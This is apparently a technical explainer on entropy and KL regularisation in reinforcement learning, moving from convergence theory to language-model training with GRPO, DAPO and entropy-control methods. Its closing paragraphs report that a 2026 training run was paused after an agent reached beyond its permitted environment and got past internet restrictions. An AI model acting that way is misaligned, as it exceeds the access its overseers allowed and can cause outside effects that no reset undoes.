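To find a policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal, the method needs the minimax number of samples from a simulator, up to logarithmic factors. Ordinary Q-learning needs $1/(1-\gamma)$ times as many even to estimate the optimal Q-values. However, the theorem for the final policy requires $\varepsilon \le 1-\gamma$, or 0.1 here, for rewards between −1 and 1. Kozuno and colleagues allow $\varepsilon$ up to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$, or 0.32, by having the agent follow the stored policies of past rounds in reverse order. They don't know whether these limits on $\varepsilon$ come from the method or from their proof.

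The entropy term makes the average give less weight to older estimates. Without it, the starting error shrinks only like $1/K$ after $K$ rounds, instead of exponentially, so the learner needs more rounds and can take fewer samples in each for the same total. The rate is still near-optimal, but only for $\varepsilon \le (1-\gamma)^2$.

Kozuno and colleagues let both weights shrink to zero while keeping their ratio fixed. This makes the policy in step 3 deterministic, so the benefit comes entirely from the averaging.

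### How much reward entropy regularisation costs

Rewarding entropy makes the learned policy slightly too random. The entropy of a policy lies between 0 and $\log A$ in every state, so the bonuses add up to at most $\tau \log A/(1-\gamma)$. With its bonuses included, the regularised optimum does at least as well as the true optimum, so it can't lose more reward than this. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (Müller and Cayci, 2024) gives a general version of this bound for any reference policy that gives every action positive probability.

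For the corridor at a temperature of 1, the bound is 6.93, but the actual loss is only 0.048. This is because Return is worth 4.56 less than Advance in cell 1, and the gap is wider everywhere else, so the regularised optimum takes Return in cell 1 about 1 per cent of the time. Halving the temperature halves the bound but cuts the loss by a factor of nearly 100, to 0.0005.

Müller and Cayci prove that this happens in every finite discounted MDP in which a policy that allows every action visits every state. Let $\Delta$ be the smallest amount by which a suboptimal action falls short of the best one in its state. For small temperatures, the loss is at most of order

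$$\tau^{-c}\, e^{-\Delta/\tau}$$

where $c$ is a constant that depends on the MDP and the reference. They also prove a lower bound that matches except for a power of $\tau$. The proof treats $1/\tau$ as time. As the temperature falls, the regularised optimum moves along the same path that an idealised policy gradient method, with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, would follow on the original reward. Along this path, the probability of each suboptimal action decays exponentially at a rate set by its shortfall. For the corridor, their explicit bound beats the simple one only at temperatures below about 0.2, although the actual loss follows the exponential pattern well before that.

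The simple bound is still close to the best that holds for all MDPs. Suppose a single state has two actions whose rewards differ by $1.28\tau$. The softmax policy picks the worse action 22 per cent of the time and loses $0.28\tau/(1-\gamma)$, compared with a bound of $0.69\tau/(1-\gamma)$. A designer who doesn't know the gaps between actions can't tell which case applies.

### Faster convergence and stable critics

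Regularisation can also speed up the search for a policy. In policy mirror descent, each round chooses the policy that maximises expected advantage minus a penalty on its KL divergence from the current policy. If the objective also rewards entropy and the advantages are exact, the method converges linearly, meaning its error shrinks by at least a constant factor per round. For the closely related natural policy gradient, Müller and Cayci cite a rate of order $e^{-\tau\eta k}$ after $k$ rounds with temperature $\tau$ and step size $\eta$. At that rate, with a step size of 1, the error halves about every 7 rounds at a temperature of 0.1 and every 69 rounds at 0.01.

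But this is the distance to the regularised optimum. To approach the true optimum, the learner also has to lower the temperature, which slows convergence. Balancing the two effects gives a total error that falls exponentially in $\sqrt{k}$. Müller and Cayci show that without regularisation, the same method's error falls like $e^{-\Delta\eta k}$, up to a power of $k$. This is eventually faster, but the regularised rate has the advantage of not depending on $\Delta$, so two nearly equal actions don't slow it down.

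Neu and colleagues found that convergence depends on the details of the penalty. They prove that TRPO converges to an optimal policy if it uses exact advantages and its original KL penalty in every state. The steady-improvement bound alone doesn't establish this. By contrast, a popular entropy-regularised policy gradient method from 2016 uses approximations that may cause it to get stuck at a bad policy or fail to converge.

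In practice, a learner has to estimate its advantages. Actor-critic methods do this with a critic, which learns values while the actor updates the policy. Regularisation can create a feedback loop between the two. The critic's targets include the KL penalty, so a very concentrated policy can produce large value estimates, which can make the next policy even more concentrated.

*Mirror Descent Actor-Critic Methods for Entropy Regularised MDPs in General Spaces* (Zorba, Šiška and Szpruch, 2026) studies when this loop stays bounded. With finitely many actions and a reference that allows all of them, the KL penalty has a fixed maximum, so the critic's weights stay bounded if its steps are small enough. With continuous actions, such as the force of a push, the KL divergence can be infinite. The paper's guarantee for one critic step per policy update then requires a discount factor below about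 0.11, even with the most favourable features.

More critic steps remove this restriction. If their number grows logarithmically with the number of policy updates, the learner stays stable for every discount factor below 1. If it grows linearly, the method converges linearly, provided the starting states cover those that an optimal policy visits. The results that use extra steps assume a linear formula can represent the Q-values of every policy. All the results use exact averages over the current policy's state distribution instead of samples, so they avoid the off-policy data that cause value divergence.

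### Does entropy solve exploration?

Entropy regularisation keeps the probability of every action positive. In this sense, it encourages exploration, as researchers often say, and ensures "persistent exploration", as Zorba and colleagues put it. But it doesn't guarantee that the learner will reach distant states in a reasonable time.

Suppose a learner in the corridor hasn't yet found the 10. It has seen Return pay 2 and Advance pay 0, and it considers all the cells equally valuable, so Advance looks worse by exactly 2. At a temperature of 1, it advances with probability $1/(1+e^2) = 0.119$. The formula for five Advances in a row then gives an average wait of about 47,000 steps:

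| Temperature | Chance of Advance | Wait, 5 cells | Wait, 20 cells | Final loss, 5 cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8% | 540 million | about $10^{35}$ | 0.0005 |
| 1 | 11.9% | 47,000 | about $3 \times 10^{18}$ | 0.048 |
| 2 | 26.9% | 970 | 350 billion | 0.54 |
| 10 | 45% | 97 | 16 million | 34 |

The last column shows how much reward, out of 65.61, the regularised optimum loses from cell 1 once the learner knows the whole corridor. In the five-cell corridor, a temperature of 2 is a decent compromise. But the wait grows exponentially with length at every temperature. With 20 cells, even an infinite temperature, which makes the learner act at random, takes 2.1 million steps, compared with 230 for R-MAX.

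At a temperature of 1, the softmax learner is about 70 times faster than one that prefers Return and acts at random 10 per cent of the time. This advantage depends on the units of reward. If every reward were ten times larger, the gap would be 20 and the softmax learner's wait would rise to about $10^{43}$ steps, while the other learner's wouldn't change.

Without an entropy bonus, a KL penalty towards the previous policy makes exploration worse over time, because Advance's apparent disadvantage of 2 adds up over the rounds. Starting from a uniform policy at a temperature of 1, the probability of Advance is 11.9 per cent after one round, 1.8 per cent after two and $2 \times 10^{-9}$ after ten. The averaging that removes random errors also makes the learner more confident in a preference that comes from missing data.

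*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) shows that entropy can fail even without a long chain. Its counterexample has one state and $N$ actions. Action 1 gives a reward of 1, and all the other actions except action 2 give slightly less. The reward for action 2 is fixed but unknown, and is equally likely to be 2 or −2, so one try reveals it. A learner with many rounds ahead should try action 2 immediately, because compared with action 1 it risks losing 3 once to gain 1 in every later round.

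Under this prior, action 2 has an expected reward of 0 and the other actions have about 1. With ten actions and a temperature of 1, a softmax learner picks action 2 about 4 per cent of the time, so it takes 25 rounds on average to try it. At a temperature of 0.2 it takes about 1,300. Raising the temperature can't bring the average wait below $N$ rounds.

O'Donoghue and colleagues find that the expected regret, averaged over the two possible rewards, is 1.5 for the best possible learner and 2 for posterior sampling, whatever the number of actions $N$. For soft Q-learning, which uses the log-sum-exp backup and a softmax policy, regret grows in proportion to $N$ even at the best temperature.

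The entropy bonus is the same for an action the learner has never tried as for one it has tried a thousand times, so it gives no reason to prefer the untried one. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a small change that fixes this. K-learning keeps the log-sum-exp backup and the softmax policy, but it sets the temperature by a schedule and adds a bonus to the reward of each pair:

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{2\,\tau\,n(s,a)}$$

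where $n(s,a)$ is the number of past tries and $\sigma$ is a constant that reflects the learner's uncertainty. Suppose $\sigma$ is 4, the temperature is 1, and the learner has tried Return 100 times and Advance once. The bonuses are 0.08 and 8, which turn a disadvantage of 2 into an advantage of 5.92 and raise the chance of Advance from 11.9 to 99.7 per cent. K-learning has a Bayesian regret bound that matches the best one for posterior sampling up to logarithms.

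O'Donoghue and colleagues also tested the methods on DeepSea, a grid in which the agent drops one row per step and reaches the only reward by moving right every time, with a small penalty for each move right. K-learning and posterior sampling coped well with larger grids, but soft Q-learning didn't. The same was true with tables and with small neural networks, where 20 networks approximated the posterior for the two methods that need one. They acknowledge that soft methods can do extremely well when exploration isn't the bottleneck, and that they are easy to implement and to combine with function approximation.

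### Needed or only helpful?

Regularisation seems clearly unnecessary for small MDPs, though it can help. The ordinary Bellman backup contracts at the same rate as the regularised one, and unregularised policy gradients can converge exponentially. Planning on an estimated model reaches the same minimax rate as the method of Kozuno and colleagues, for a much wider range of errors. None of these methods needs a temperature, and directed exploration is far better than entropy at finding distant rewards.

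The best argument that regularisation is necessary concerns learners whose value estimates stay noisy however long they train. If such a learner acts greedily on its latest estimates, it keeps making mistakes no matter how many rounds it trains for. It has to combine information from many rounds, but storing a neural network from every round takes a lot of memory. A KL penalty to the previous policy lets the learner combine this information while storing only that policy.

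This argument shows that the learner needs averaging, which it can also get in other ways. It could average its Q-values directly, or draw enough samples in each round to make the noise negligible. Speedy Q-learning (2011) averages its estimates and has no explicit penalty, but Kozuno and colleagues point out that it is equivalent to a special case of mirror descent value iteration with only the KL term. Whether a noisy learner needs regularisation therefore depends partly on whether such averaging counts as regularisation. Either way, the learner doesn't need a random policy or a permanent pull towards a reference.

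The answer also depends on what the designer wants. Liu (2026), in *Sharp Sample Complexity of KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning*, studies learners with a simulator and a fixed reference, and finds that the number of samples needed to come within $\varepsilon$ of the *regularised* optimum is of order

$$\frac{SA}{(1-\gamma)^3\,\varepsilon\,\max\{\varepsilon, \tau\}}$$

up to logarithms and a smaller term that doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$. No algorithm can do better when $\varepsilon$ is small enough. Once $\varepsilon$ is below the temperature, halving the error takes only twice as many samples instead of four times. With a temperature of 0.5 and an error of 0.05, regularisation reduces the number of samples by a factor of ten.

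The saving disappears if the designer uses the penalty only to reach the unregularised optimum. With two actions and a discount factor of 0.9, the simple bound guarantees a bias of at most 0.05 only if the temperature is below about 0.007. That temperature is far smaller than the error, so the sample count is the same as without regularisation. A large gap between actions would allow a higher temperature, but an unregularised planner benefits too, because its policy is exactly optimal once its Q-value errors are below half the gap. A fixed reference therefore saves samples mainly when staying close to it is part of the goal.

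## Language-model training as a test of these ideas

Developers use reinforcement learning to improve language models at mathematics, programming and other tasks where a program can check the answer. This training uses some of the same tools, including clipping, entropy control and KL penalties, but researchers disagree about which are necessary.

### Writing text as an MDP

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the usual MDP, the state is the prompt plus the text written so far, and the action is the next token. Transitions are deterministic because the next state is always the current text with the new token added at the end. The reward is 0 until the answer is complete, and then a checker gives 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The policy is the language model, which assigns a probability to every possible next token.

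As long as the model only writes text, the transition dynamics are fully known. The trainer can restart from any prompt or half-finished answer, so the learner effectively has simulator access and unrestricted resets. The model can also correct a bad step later in the same answer.

The problem is difficult because it is so large. With 100,000 possible tokens, there are $10^{50}$ possible texts of just ten tokens. A policy choosing tokens uniformly at random would almost never write a correct solution to a hard problem, so nearly all its rewards would be 0.

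When a language model uses tools, the dynamics become partly unknown, because the model can't work out the result of a web search from its query. Its actions may also affect something outside the text.

### What the pretrained model contributes

Training starts from a model that has already learned to predict a large amount of human text. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) call this starting point a "double-edged sword" in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*.

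A pretrained starting policy makes exploration feasible. Before any reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, solved 9.9 per cent of the training problems on a single try. The corridor shows the same effect on a small scale. A learner whose starting policy advances 90 per cent of the time collects its first reward of 10 after 6.9 steps on average, compared with 62 for a purely random learner.

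However, the starting policy limits what the learner finds. The learner can reinforce only the answers it samples, and nearly all of these resemble what the pretrained model would have written. Answers that differ are usually nonsense and get no reward, so training makes them even rarer. Suppose the corridor learner's starting policy advances 90 per cent of the time in cells 1 to 4 but only once in 1,000 visits to cell 5. Starting from cell 1, the learner then earns the reward of 10 in five actions about once in 1,500 attempts, while a learner acting at random earns it once in 32.

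### Prompts without a gradient

Many of these experiments use group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a variant of PPO. For each prompt it samples a group of $G$ answers and compares their rewards with each other:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If 4 out of 16 answers are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. The learner makes the tokens of the correct answers more likely and those of the wrong ones less likely. GRPO has no value network and doesn't bootstrap, so it avoids the deadly triad.

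If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the prompt provides no gradient. This happens in about one in 33,000 groups for a problem the model solves half the time, but in 85 per cent of groups for one it solves 1 per cent of the time.

*DAPO* (2025), by Yu, Zhang and colleagues, introduces a method of the same name that discards prompts whose sampled answers are all correct or all wrong, and samples others to replace them. DAPO also drops GRPO's KL penalty, loosens one of the clipping limits and treats long answers differently. With Qwen2.5-32B as the starting model, these changes together raised the score on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, from 30 to 50 per cent. An earlier run by the company DeepSeek had reached 47 per cent from the same model with twice as many training steps.

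The filter, added last, brought the largest single gain, from 42 to 50 per cent. But the researchers added their changes in only one order, so the filter might help less without the other changes. In a comparison of six algorithms by Yue and colleagues, DAPO solved 26.5 per cent of held-out problems on one try, compared with 25.1 for GRPO and 28.1 for the best method. DAPO also needed three to six times as many samples per batch. *DAPO* reports that the extra sampling hardly affected total training time, because the model needed fewer updates and the longest answers already took up most of the time.

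The filter avoids wasted updates, but it doesn't help the learner explore. It sets aside prompts on which every answer fails, including the problems the model can't yet solve. A corridor learner that ignored every walk without a reward of 10 would avoid learning to prefer Return, but it would not find its first reward of 10 any sooner.

### Entropy collapse

When the DAPO team first tried PPO and GRPO, the policy's entropy fell quickly and some groups of answers became nearly identical. Researchers call this entropy collapse.

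*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (2025), by Cui, Zhang and colleagues, tracks the fall in eleven open models from four families, trained without a KL penalty. In the first 200 updates, about a twelfth of the training, entropy fell by 73 per cent and the models made 76 per cent of their eventual gain in performance. A simple curve fitted the relation between entropy $H$ and the validation score $R$:

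$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ depend on the model and the data. Values estimated from the first 36 updates predicted the scores over the next 200 with an error of about 1 per cent. When the entropy $H$ reaches 0, the predicted score is $b - a$, which Cui and colleagues regard as a ceiling.

Their explanation starts from the fact that a language model is a softmax policy. Let $z(a)$ be the number that the softmax turns into the probability of token $a$. For a small update $\Delta z$, the change in entropy is approximately

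$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}_{a \sim \pi}\big(\log \pi(a),\; \Delta z(a)\big)$$

Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 90 and 10 per cent, which gives an entropy of 0.325. If only the likely token leads to a correct answer, its advantage is 0.1 and the other token's is −0.9. Adding a tenth of its advantage to each $z$ lowers the entropy to 0.306. If only the unlikely token leads to a correct answer, the same update rule raises the entropy to 0.345. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that already have high probability are the correct ones. In the experiments the covariance was positive most of the time, which explains the steady decline in entropy.

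It is less clear that falling entropy *causes* performance to level off. The best policy in a deterministic MDP needs no randomness, so a learner should usually lose some entropy as it improves. The curve's good fit would be unsurprising even if entropy and performance both only reflected how much the model had learned.

Entropy could plausibly affect performance, though, by limiting the size of the policy's gradient. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR with a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (2026) cites a result that it does so in training without entropy control. This makes sense, because a nearly deterministic policy writes almost the same answer 16 times, which leaves little to compare. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) still describes the findings on entropy and performance as conflicting and treats causation as an open question.

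*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) finds that more severe collapse also goes with worse calibration, meaning that the model's confidence is a poorer guide to its accuracy.

### Keeping entropy up

A uniform bonus for randomness seems not to be enough. *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* reports that neither an entropy bonus nor a KL penalty towards the starting model was effective, and that more selective changes worked better.

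DAPO raises PPO's upper clipping limit from its usual value of 0.2 to 0.28. At 0.2, the limit mainly restrains unlikely tokens, since a token with a probability of 90 per cent can still rise to 100 per cent in one round. With the higher limit, a token needs 16 rounds instead of 22 to rise from 1 to 50 per cent. DAPO keeps the lower limit at 0.2 because loosening it would let the learner push unlikely tokens towards zero.

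*Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) supports this explanation with a proof that, when rewards are random and certain other conditions hold, the upper clipping limit lowers entropy and the lower limit raises it. Random rewards contain no information about the task, so some of the collapse may come from the algorithm rather than from what the model has learned.

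Cui and colleagues instead act on the small share of tokens with the highest covariance, which cause most of the decline. Clip-Cov leaves some of these tokens out of the update, and KL-Cov applies a KL penalty to them alone. The documentation of a training library, verl's *Recipe* (2025), gives their results, averaged over seven mathematics benchmarks:

| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|
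| GRPO | 38.6 | 45.8 |
| GRPO with a higher upper limit | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| Clip-Cov | 40.4 | 50.3 |
| KL-Cov | 40.6 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov beat GRPO on all seven benchmarks with both models. After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high. Clip-Cov did worse than GRPO on one benchmark with both models. These results are better evidence than the fitted curve that entropy affects performance, because the researchers changed the training and performance improved. But the changes also affect which tokens the model learns from, so the gain might not come from entropy itself.

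High entropy alone isn't enough either. *DAPO* associates excessive entropy with gibberish and repetition. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training failures, describes runs without Clip-Cov in which entropy didn't collapse but accuracy fluctuated without a clear trend. In another run, which used Clip-Cov, an early improvement was followed by a collapse in answer length. It concludes that Clip-Cov slows collapse but doesn't always prevent it.

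### Does training narrow what the model can do?

A model can get better on average while losing the ability to solve some problems. Yue and colleagues tested for this using pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2 per cent of the time, and training raises the first to 90 per cent but lowers the second to zero. The average score on one try rises from 2 to 45 per cent. With 256 tries, however, the base model has a 99.4 per cent chance of solving each problem, while the trained model never solves the second.

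They compared base and trained models from several families on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, with up to 1,024 samples per problem. The trained models were better at small $k$, but the base models caught up and overtook them, typically when $k$ was in the tens or hundreds. One experiment followed Qwen2.5-7B through GRPO training without a KL penalty and tested it on 821 held-out problems:

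| Training steps | Solved on one try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The loss after 450 steps was about 43 problems. Most of it came after step 150, when performance on one try was improving only slowly. On AIME 2024, another trained model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once, and its base model solved those and four more. The overlap was less complete in programming, where the trained model solved 20 of about 50 problems in one range, including one that the base model hadn't.

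Lower entropy explains only part of this. Yue and colleagues sampled from a trained model at a higher temperature, so that its answers were as random as the base model's. This helped slightly, but the base model still solved more problems at large $k$.

One objection is that a model may reach the right answer by luck, which becomes more likely with hundreds of tries. The researchers therefore read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest AIME problems. Of the six problems they could judge for each model, the base model had at least one valid solution to five and the trained model to four. Such judgements are difficult. One base-model answer that they print as correct reaches the right number, 73, through two arithmetic errors of 100 that cancel out. The programming results are less vulnerable to luck because the code has to pass a set of tests.

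*DAPO* also uses the same problem, about the possessions of 900 residents, as an example of reflective behaviour in a trained model. The model calculates that 54.75 people own all four items, notices that this can't be right and tries another approach. *DAPO* reports that such checking was almost absent early in training and describes it as a new mode of reasoning. But in the answer Yue and colleagues print, the untrained 7B model also notices an impossible result and starts again. They selected this answer from 2,048 samples, so the behaviour was possible before training, even if it was rare.

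In contrast, *Toward Scientific Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports that three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters kept a clear lead over their base versions as $k$ grew, and interprets this as a sign of stronger reasoning. But it tested only up to 16 samples, a range in which Yue and colleagues would also expect the trained model to lead.

ProRL (2025) is a more direct reply. It aims to show that reinforcement learning can extend what the base model could do, by training for longer, keeping a KL penalty and resetting the reference policy during training. Such an extension would be consistent with the results of Yue and colleagues, who leave open whether more training on a larger scale would eventually beat the base model. Their runs show only that the ordinary method narrowed these models within a few hundred steps.

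They also found that distillation, in which a model learns from answers written by a stronger one, raised performance at every $k$ they tested. Distillation avoids the exploration problem because it gives the learner examples that it would rarely or never have sampled itself.

### The dispute over the KL penalty

GRPO originally included a KL penalty towards the starting model. The argument for removing it is that a model learning to write long chains of reasoning has to move far from where it began. *DAPO* contrasts this with training on human preferences, where the aim is to adjust the model's behaviour without changing it too much.

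The usefulness of a KL penalty also depends on the type of reward. When a second model estimates the reward, that model may be accurate only for text like its training data, and the penalty helps keep the policy near such text. A checker that compares the final answer with the correct one doesn't become less accurate as the policy moves away from the starting model. It can still reward bad reasoning that happens to give the right answer, but this can happen near the starting model too.

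*Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) warns that, without the penalty, the policy may drift into incoherent or irrelevant text. *Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (2025) cites an argument that the penalty preserves entropy, stabilises learning and reduces overfitting to misleading rewards, but leaves it out because recent work found its effect on reasoning tasks to be negligible or harmful.

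Direct tests are scarce. *DAPO* does not report the effect of removing the penalty alone, so its 20-point improvement is weak evidence on this question. Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a weight of 0.001 to GRPO. With the penalty, the model performed about as well on one try but solved far fewer problems within 128 tries. This result goes against the idea that staying near the base model preserves its range, but it is only one comparison with one weight, and such a large effect from such a small penalty needs confirmation.

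Longer training may make a penalty more useful, but it also makes a fixed reference more restrictive. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that continuing a run with the same settings led to a sharp drop in programming scores. In other cases, performance levelled off while the KL divergence from the reference suddenly rose. Resetting the reference policy and the optimiser's internal state restored stability, but since both were reset together, it isn't clear how much each contributed.

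The formula for a KL-regularised optimum shows why resetting the reference can help. Suppose the reference gives correct answers a total probability of 1 per cent, the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and the temperature is 0.5. The regularised optimum then gives correct answers a probability of 7 per cent, and more training with the same reference can't improve on this. If this policy becomes the new reference, the probability at the next optimum is 36 per cent, and after another reset it is 80 per cent. The penalty now limits how far the policy moves in each stage instead of how far it moves in total. But if the policy has lost some useful kind of answer by the time of a reset, the penalty will no longer pull it back towards that answer.

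The evidence against a uniform penalty towards the starting model doesn't count against restraining updates in general. DAPO drops the reference penalty but still clips its updates. Clipping is particularly relevant there because DAPO makes 16 updates from each round of sampled answers. By the last update, the data come from a policy that is 15 updates old, so they are slightly off-policy. KL-Cov successfully uses a KL penalty, but only on a small share of tokens.

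Several methods have made large gains on problems with checkable answers without penalising divergence from the starting model, so the penalty isn't necessary for progress on such problems. It is still unclear whether it helps over much longer runs or when the reward is less reliable.

### Tools and live systems

Most of this evidence comes from models that write a single answer and receive a score. Yue and colleagues suggest that agents could get past the limits of the pretrained model by acting over many turns and learning from what happens. An agent that can run code or search the web may receive information it would never have written itself.

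When the agent can act on outside systems, the trainer loses some of the advantages of working with text alone. Starting a new episode clears the conversation, but it doesn't undo an email the agent has sent or a change it has made on someone else's server. Unless the whole environment is a copy that the trainer can restore, the reset applies only to part of the state.

In September 2026, OpenAI stopped a training run after an agent reached beyond its permitted environment, as Business Standard reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. The assumption of free resets may fail in such cases, because a trainer can't count on undoing effects outside the environment it controls. Exploration was not necessarily the cause, since the agent may have expected the action to help with its task.
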